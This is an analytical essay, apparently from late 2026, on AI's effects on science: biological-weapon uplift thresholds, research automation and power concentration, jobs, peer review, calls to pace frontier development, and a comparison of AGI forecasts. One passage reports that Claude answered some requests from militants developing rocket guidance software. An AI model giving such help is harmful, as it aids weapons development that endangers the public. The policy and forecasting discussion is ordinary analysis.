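Few people want to kill thousands of strangers, and few could make a biological weapon. If one person in a million had the motive and one in 10,000 had the skill, and the two were unrelated, then among 8 billion people 8,000 would have the motive and, on average, fewer than one would have both. If AI gave the skill to one person in ten, the number with both would rise to 800. These figures are invented, but they show why Amodei worries about a world in which everyone has a "superintelligent genius in their pocket", as SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him.

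The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example. It had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s apparently harmed nobody. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed at least 13 people. Making a biological weapon evidently required practical skill as well as scientific training.

AI companies set separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it could complete the whole production cycle by itself when connected to laboratory equipment. The Critical level is more relevant here because inventing a new threat takes research, and a system that could do it would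 have much of a scientist's ability. Anthropic's thresholds also distinguish known weapons (CB-1) from novel ones (CB-2). In the system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

This is a company's judgement about its own model, and direct measurements are scarce. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit for beginners in the laboratory, but it used models from 2025. Outside biology, militants in Yemen used Claude's coding tools to develop guidance software for rockets, according to a Washington Post investigation described in Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*. Claude blocked many of their requests but answered some. When a test of a guided rocket failed,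 the militants asked Claude what had gone wrong, but they never succeeded in developing the weapons.

Besides knowledge, a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and time to practise without attracting attention. Many companies that make DNA to order also screen their customers. Automated laboratories could reduce the need for practical skill if they accepted orders from anyone, so their owners would need to screen customers too.

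### A research workforce that money can buy

A government that wants 10,000 more weapons scientists today has to recruit people, who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. If machines could do the work, it would need only chips, electricity and access to a model. In his January essay, Amodei describes such machines as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and argues that power grows faster than the institutions that are supposed to restrain it.

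Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of about 20 million workers, if the models were good enough. Companies can also keep their best models to themselves. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result and hundreds of other mathematical findings while the model that produced them was still unreleased.

But no company has yet turned such an advantage into lasting dominance. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thought in September that Anthropic and OpenAI would be hard to catch (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claims the last of them ranks first on one coding index. Amodei himself says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart,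 and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The size of that lead matters less than the speed of progress. If AI improved ten times as fast as before, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Competition therefore protects against concentration only if progress stays fairly slow or the companies that are behind speed up too.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has called on all AI companies, including his own, to devote the vast majority of their computing power to customers instead of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. This would spread the benefits more widely. Outsiders would need to see how each company divides its computing power between the two to check compliance.

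### Jobs, beginners and credit

There is little good evidence on whether AI has reduced the number of scientists. The reports that junior hires make up a falling share of hiring at Anthropic, and that OpenAI's researchers would rather give up colleagues than coding agents, both come from AI companies, and neither shows that anyone lost a job. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data behind a 2024 study that had seemed to offer better evidence. In that study, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an AI tool had helped a company's materials scientists discover 44 per cent more materials, and that 82 per cent of them were less satisfied with their work.

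Cheaper output may help scientists less than it helped nineteenth-century weavers, because governments and charities pay for much of science, usually from fixed budgets. A laboratory with a million dollars a year can pay ten researchers 100,000 dollars each. If it spends 300,000 dollars on agents, it can pay only seven, even if it produces twice as many results. Employment would not fall only if funders responded to cheaper discoveries by spending more on them.

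Junior scientists acquire judgement partly by doing routine analyses and seeing which ones go wrong, and AI agents take over this work first. A laboratory that stopped hiring juniors could save money for years before it ran out of experienced people to supervise its machines. Even experts may lose skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for finding precancerous growths. When doctors worked without the tool, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before it arrived. The study did not assign doctors at random, so a heavier workload or other changes could explain part of the fall. The finding also may not apply to interpreting experiments, which is a different skill.

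AI could also help beginners start real research earlier, as it did for the 16-year-old who solved combinatorial conjectures with her own AI system. It is unclear whether she learned as much as she would have by working alone, and few laboratories have tested how using AI affects what their trainees learn. They could test this by occasionally asking trainees to work without it.

Credit matters to scientists because universities use it to decide whom to hire. Journals generally refuse to list an AI as an author because it can't take responsibility for errors, so the people who used it get the credit. Universities can then learn less from a publication about what its author can do. The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery raises another problem, which is that a group that shares its unpublished ideas with a model may come to suspect that the model's maker has used them. A log of who contributed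 what would help universities judge authors, but it would only partly settle such suspicions.

### Who will read all the papers?

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined about two million manuscripts on three preprint servers, where scientists post papers before peer review. After scientists apparently began writing with language models, their output rose by between roughly a third and 60 per cent, depending on the server. Journals used to be more likely to accept papers with complex prose, but among the AI-assisted manuscripts, those with complex prose were less likely to be accepted. The researchers inferred the use of AI from the text, and productive scientists may also be quicker to adopt new tools, which could explain some of the increase.

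The number of reviewers has not grown as fast as the number of papers. If the same reviewers receive 50 per cent more papers, each must do 50 per cent more work or read less carefully. Many seem to have used AI to write their reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI wrote 21 per cent of the nearly 76,000 reviews for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference.

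AI reviewers might help, since they found many of the faults that human experts later identified in a study by Kirgis and colleagues. But if models write the papers and similar models review them, both may overlook the same mistakes. Replication would expose some of these, but it takes far more work than writing another paper. Fields with formal proofs or cheap automated experiments can therefore catch such mistakes much more easily than, say, field ecology.

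### Expected benefits in medicine, energy and materials

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows that people can die when cures are delayed. Governments have high hopes for AI too. The American Genesis Mission, an executive order of 2025, directs the Department of Energy and other science agencies to adopt AI. Long (2025) reports in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* that 24 technology companies sent representatives to the first official meeting about it.

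The measured benefits are much smaller. One of the most advanced cases is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the target protein and design the molecule. In a randomised trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and short, and people directed the research. Larger trials still have to show that the drug works and is safe, and then patients have to be able to afford it.

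Better materials for energy must also be durable and cheap to make. Perovskites, a family of crystals, are an example that predates the current AI systems. The best laboratory solar cells made from them went from about 4 per cent efficiency in 2009 to more than 25 per cent a decade or so later, but they wear out much faster than silicon panels, which usually come with a 25-year guarantee. A machine could propose thousands of improved perovskites in a day, but somebody would still have to find out which ones survive for years on a roof and which ones a factory can make cheaply. Tests at high heat and humidity speed this up, though they may miss slower kinds of damage. Before these tests, chemists must confirm that the machine has identified the material correctly, as the A-Lab dispute showed.

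The case for large benefits is therefore strongest where ideas are scarce and testing is quick. AI can still help where testing is slow, by identifying better candidates for trials. A three-month slowdown in AI could delay a cure by three months, unless the drug would have had to wait for a trial anyway.

### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that capabilities might then develop too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives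 also signed the letter. By one rough count, the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, found it far too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. Zvi replied in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that so many people were able to sign because the wording was mild.

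Amodei went further in his September essay, proposing that companies admit independent evaluators and that democratic countries coordinate the pace of AI, then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for research on its successors. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait that exempts safety research. It has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that since mid-October six METR researchers have had much the same access to new models as employees do.

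A compulsory wait would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. If the wait were the only delay, a 90-day rule would allow at most four generations a year, each building on the last, compared with 26 under Anthropic's 14-day rule. Progress would continue, because older models could keep working during the wait. The exemption for safety research may be hard to apply, because safety research can include making training data for the next model.

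The most common objection to slowing down is that China would not. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This objection is strong against a long pause by one country but weaker against a short wait. If each generation of models lost the full 90 days, an American lead of 6 to 12 months would last for two to four generations, and the actual loss should be smaller because the older models keep working. Amodei also wants to preserve the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. That makes an agreement harder to reach, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times has already described his plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

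Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI, and that companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives Amodei a commercial interest. That is a reason to check his claims carefully, but a six-week delay in training seems unlikely to attract investors.

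Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that audits will have any force, and says companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised.

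### Official responses and the missing trigger

President Trump refused to slow down. On 29 September he and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and sets no common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The controls concern cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorised hacking, and none of the promises mentions automated research.

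A new government task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early February 2027. Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains similar requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The law firm adds that companies that coordinate their pace may breach competition law, and that plaintiffs have already sued over such coordination.

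Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Britain, France and Japan among the governments, but neither the United States nor China. The companies promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. The promise therefore applies inside the companies, where automated research happens, although the declaration refers only to growing autonomy and loss of control, not to automated research.

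| Response | Who has accepted it | Does it name automated research? | What would trigger action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July) | Employees, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's support | Yes | Nothing specified |
| White House accord (September) | Six companies | No | Problems that the controls or audits find |
| Paris Declaration (November) | Nine governments and nine companies | No | Nothing specified |
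| Amodei's proposed law (November) | Nobody yet | Yes | Each new model that advances the frontier |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Yes | Each new model that advances the frontier |

None of these responses requires action when automation reaches a stated level. Amodei's wait would apply to every new frontier model, however much of the research behind it AI had done. This avoids arguments about how to measure automation, but the rules would not tighten as people's share of the research shrank. Only the companies' own safety policies tie duties to a level of automated research. OpenAI's, for example, calls for a halt at the Critical level. The companies chose those levels, judge for themselves whether they have reached them, and can change them, as Anthropic did in February.

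## When do forecasters expect the threshold to be crossed?

Few people have forecast when machines could replace scientists, although how soon governments need a trigger for automated research depends on that date. Most published dates are for a different event, such as machines doing every task or every office job. Some forecasters also give a date that assumes the event will happen.

### Every task or every occupation

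Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10 per cent of the people AI Impacts wrote to replied, and the group analysed 1,580 of the replies. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

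Some respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. In the latest survey, the combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance of reaching this point by 2042. The definition covers all of a scientist's tasks, including bench work, but respondents were to consider what is feasible rather than what people adopt, so universities could still be employing scientists long after that date.

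AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their 50 per cent date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. This is odd because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. In the 2023 survey, the gap was 69 years, with dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

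AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large. One likely reason is that the occupation questions start with particular jobs and ask respondents to name one that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon or a priest may give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. People may also find it hard to ignore licences, trust and the law when they imagine a whole job. Even specialists mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the 69-year gap but describes high-level machine intelligence as doing most professions as well as a typical human, a much lower standard that comes from an older poll.

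In 2016, AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that their own job would be automated by roughly the end of this century. They gave the same chance that every task would be automated by 2061, even though AI research is one of those tasks. These answers are ten years old and are weak evidence of what researchers expect now, but they show that the same inconsistency affects forecasts for the job most relevant to an intelligence explosion.

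A smaller change of wording also affects forecasts. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which an event has a given probability, and others for the probability of the event by a given year. In 2016, the median respondent to the first version gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance within 40 years, while the median respondent to the second gave it a 30 per cent chance over the same period.

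### A median with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

The panel forecast the arrival of AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system can cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100. Assuming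 it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The 2050 date assumes that the panel agrees this century, and so leaves out the 20 per cent chance that it does not. The overall chance by any year is the conditional chance multiplied by 80 per cent. News reports can easily misstate the forecast as "experts expect AGI by 2050".

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
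|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance therefore reaches 50 per cent between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if it rises steadily between those years. The multiplication is exact for one person's forecasts but only approximate for a panel, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date.

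A system that met this definition would do most of a scientist's desk work. It could still leave out a tenth of the tasks, which might include choosing the research question.

### Metaculus

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the two best-known AGI questions use lists of tests instead of a panel. On 26 July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters gave a median date of August 2028 for "weakly general" AI. One system would have to pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. For the "first general AI system", about 1,900 forecasters gave a median date of October 2032. That system would have to pass a two-hour Turing test with pictures and sound, answer exam and programming questions, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

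These criteria are much easier to check than "every task", but neither list includes any research. The questions could resolve without a machine making a single discovery, and a system that could do all of theoretical physics would fail the second question if it couldn't build the car.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development. Its forecasts come closest to predicting when AI will replace human scientists, but they cover only scientists who work on AI.

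The AI Futures Project's first milestone is the automated coder, which it defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. A company could reach this point while its engineers were still doing valuable work, as long as losing them would hurt it less than losing AI. In April 2026 the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

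The second milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do every part of AI research, so human researchers are no longer needed. This includes what the group calls research taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth trying. A third milestone, which the group calls "top-expert-dominating AI", extends beyond AI research to other sciences. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, describes it as AI that equals or exceeds the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

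In November 2026 the group's forecasts moved sharply after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the new figures. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much; Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters also give top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent.

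### Legg and Hassabis

Shane Legg has hardly changed his forecast date for human-level AI in fifteen years. According to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人*, he first published a forecast of a 50 per cent chance by 2028 at the end of 2011 and repeated it in October 2023. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he told the Financial Times he was still "comfortable" with 50 per cent for minimal AGI. He also said it was too early to claim that AGI had arrived. Minimal AGI does not require the ability to do research, so this is not a forecast of when AI could replace scientists. Full AGI does require that ability, and Legg puts it three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived during 2028, full AGI would follow in 2031 to 2034.

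Demis Hassabis has changed his forecast much more. At Davos in January 2026 he said AGI was five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036. By early summer he was saying "2030 plus or minus a year", as Marcus notes. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports a later interview in which he said two to three years, or 2028 to 2029. If he still means a machine with Einstein's creativity and an athlete's body, this is one of the boldest forecasts yet. He may now have a weaker standard in mind, since he didn't restate the definition each time. He has also acknowledged that he sometimes uses urgent language so that governments and the public take the subject seriously.

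### The forecasts compared

| Event | Who, and when | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, December 2024 | 50% by 2042, if science isn't disrupted |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, December 2024 | 50% by 2098, on the same condition |
| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Experts, April to May 2026 | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
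| The same | Superforecasters, April to May 2026 | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus's "weakly general" AI | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus's "first general AI system" | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | Median October 2032 |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2026 | Medians mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
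| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Minimal AGI | Legg, September 2026 | 50% by 2028 |
| AGI | Hassabis, 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |

### Different meanings or different beliefs?

Some of these differences come only from how the questions were worded. The dates of 2042 and 2098 come from researchers recruited in the same way in the same month, so different knowledge of AI can't explain the gap. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent of 103 researchers polled by Cybernews in October 2026 said AGI already existed. Cybernews asked about a system that does "a wide range" of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person, and today's models arguably do. The sample is small, and Playtech doesn't establish how representative it was.

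Forecasts still differ when their definitions are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI resembles top-expert-dominating AI but requires less ability, because it has to beat the 90th percentile rather than the very best. It must also be on sale at a limited price, but that could hardly add decades. Yet the panel's figures imply about a 20 per cent chance by 2039, while the AI Futures Project gives at least 35 per cent before 2028. The experts answered six months before METR's report, and some would probably give earlier dates today. Most of the gap still has to come from disagreement about what AI will be able to do. The same is true of the gap between Hassabis and Marcus, because Marcus says he shares Hassabis's strict definition and expects no AGI this decade.

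One factual dispute is whether past trends will continue. The AI Futures Project has relied heavily on METR's time horizons, which have grown very quickly. Naam objects that the 80 per cent success horizon for real research tasks at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. His evidence comes from work closer to a scientist's job, but it covers four months at one company, and an AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, argue that each unit of AI progress has been getting more expensive. That wouldn't stop the trend soon, but the trend would depend on ever larger budgets.

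The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80 per cent success. The median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. At that level of reliability, a model would still fail one such task in five, and a research project involves many of them in sequence. Someone who thinks models will learn to catch their own errors can expect replacement soon after this point, while someone who doubts it would expect it years later.

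Physical experiments matter most for sciences other than AI research. Tadepalli argues that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and are not evidence about the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outperforms experts in every field. People who forecast later dates mostly expect the delay to come in that step, for instance because somebody has to collect data in fields where little exists. He finds this plausible but doesn't claim to have settled it. The objection seems right to me for forecasts that treat one step as proof of the other, but it doesn't affect the 2027 date for AI researchers.

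Another of his objections does affect that date. He suspects that extra computing power for experiments, as opposed to training, was an important cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, better AI speeds up research less than METR's estimate suggests.

The same measured speed-up today is consistent with very different arrival dates, depending on whether it holds, grows or fades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superhuman AI researcher needs four more years of progress at the old pace, and that progress now runs twice as fast. If the new pace holds, the AI researcher arrives in two years. If feedback also doubles the pace every year, it arrives in about fifteen months. If the speed-up was a one-off effect of buying more chips and soon fades, it takes nearly the full four years.

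*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They broadly agreed that AI would move from assisting with AI development to doing it autonomously, but disagreed about when. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

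Forecasts of when AI will replace scientists can't be checked yet, but other forecasts by some of the same people can. In 2016, AI Impacts' respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to write high-school essays by 2026. ChatGPT was writing them by the end of 2022. The respondents' 50 per cent date for machines doing every task has moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2059, then 2047, then 2042. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, whereas the passage of time alone would have reduced it to 37.

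Forecasters who use evidence well should be about as likely to move a date earlier as later. A run of revisions in the same direction suggests that they reacted too slowly each time, though three revisions are a short run and AI Impacts widened its sample in 2023. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had already reported a median of about 2040 to 2050, with a 90 per cent chance by 2075, from a poll conducted years earlier. Respondents to that poll were predicting when machines could do most professions as well as a typical person, so researchers now give a similar date for something much harder.

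The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was also too cautious in the short run. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the longest 80 per cent time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. Naam's figure of about 4 hours would already exceed the forecast.

People who follow AI closely have done somewhat better. The AI Futures Project collected forecasts for 2025, and its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The same forecasters' median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030. One year of roughly accurate benchmark forecasts supports that date only a little, because benchmarks measure well-defined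 tasks and the date depends on everything they leave out.

The AI Futures Project's record on its own milestones is mixed. In December 2025 its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* presented this as a delay to a prediction for 2027, though 2027 was the year in the group's scenario. Kokotajlo pointed out that the group had expected a later date even when it published the scenario, and gave his own estimate as "around 2030". In April the group judged that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By November it said that, if METR was right, AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this about a 4 per cent chance.

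Revising forecasts in both directions is a good sign because it suggests that forecasters are responding to evidence. But shifts of two or three years within eight months also show that any single date deserves little confidence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a careful forecaster of AI research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's central estimate was about 2, although its range starts at 1.3.

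Anthropic made a bolder forecast in 2025, and its deadline is now close. The company predicted that "powerful AI", which Amodei had described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, would emerge by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but had to make it more precise before it could be proved wrong, and judged it unlikely to come true. That doubt looks justified so far, since Anthropic's researchers were still using the models mainly as assistants in October. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 will probably lead to an argument about whether the company has met it, as its research intern target did.

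### A question someone could settle

People can still argue about whether a written threshold has been crossed if nobody has agreed who decides. Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy, while a simple reading of METR's central estimate falls short of it. A good forecasting question therefore has to name a judge as well as a test. A question about the replacement of scientists could read as follows.

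*In a trial completed before 1 January 2036, will AI systems do the research of yeast geneticists at least as well as human-led groups with the same budget?*

- The field is yeast genetics, including the laboratory work. Teaching and fundraising don't count.
- The reference humans are the leaders of ten ordinary research groups, each with a doctorate and at least five years of research since. Ten comparable laboratories, chosen at random, have AI in place of scientists.
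- In the AI laboratories, people may restock supplies, repair equipment and sign forms that the law requires, for up to five hours a week. They may not suggest a question, hypothesis, experiment or interpretation, and a public log records everything they do.
- Each group gets 1 million dollars a year for three years. This has to cover staff, robots, materials and computing at the price any customer would pay.
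- Each group chooses its own questions and submits up to five findings. Laboratories with no stake in the result try to repeat them.
- The judges are five yeast geneticists chosen by a scientific society, none with financial ties to an AI company. Without knowing who produced a finding, they decide whether it would deserve a place in a good specialist journal.
- The answer is yes if the median AI group has at least as many findings that pass both checks as the median human group. If nobody completes such a trial in time, the question is void.

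Yeast genetics is a suitable field for the test because experiments take days and robots have worked in the field since the robot scientist Adam. A yes would therefore not apply to fields where experiments take years. The five-hour limit is arbitrary, but it is clear to forecasters, and others could use the log to apply a stricter one. With only ten groups on each side, luck could decide a close result.

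Voiding the question if no trial takes place keeps the forecast from depending on whether anyone will pay roughly 60 million dollars for one, but it brings back the problem of the conditional median. Funders are more likely to pay for a trial once the machines look good, so the chance of a yes given a trial will be higher than the chance that machines could do the job in an average year before 2036. Forecasters should therefore also estimate the chance of a trial. If they put that at 30 per cent, and the chance of a yes given a trial at 60 per cent, the chance of seeing machines pass would be 18 per cent.

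None of the dates in the table answers this question. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could still forecast "no" without contradiction, because that system might never learn to keep a yeast culture free of contamination. If a forecaster expects machines to do every task more cheaply by 2035, they should forecast "yes" for any trial that starts after that date, but a three-year trial starting then would finish too late to count.
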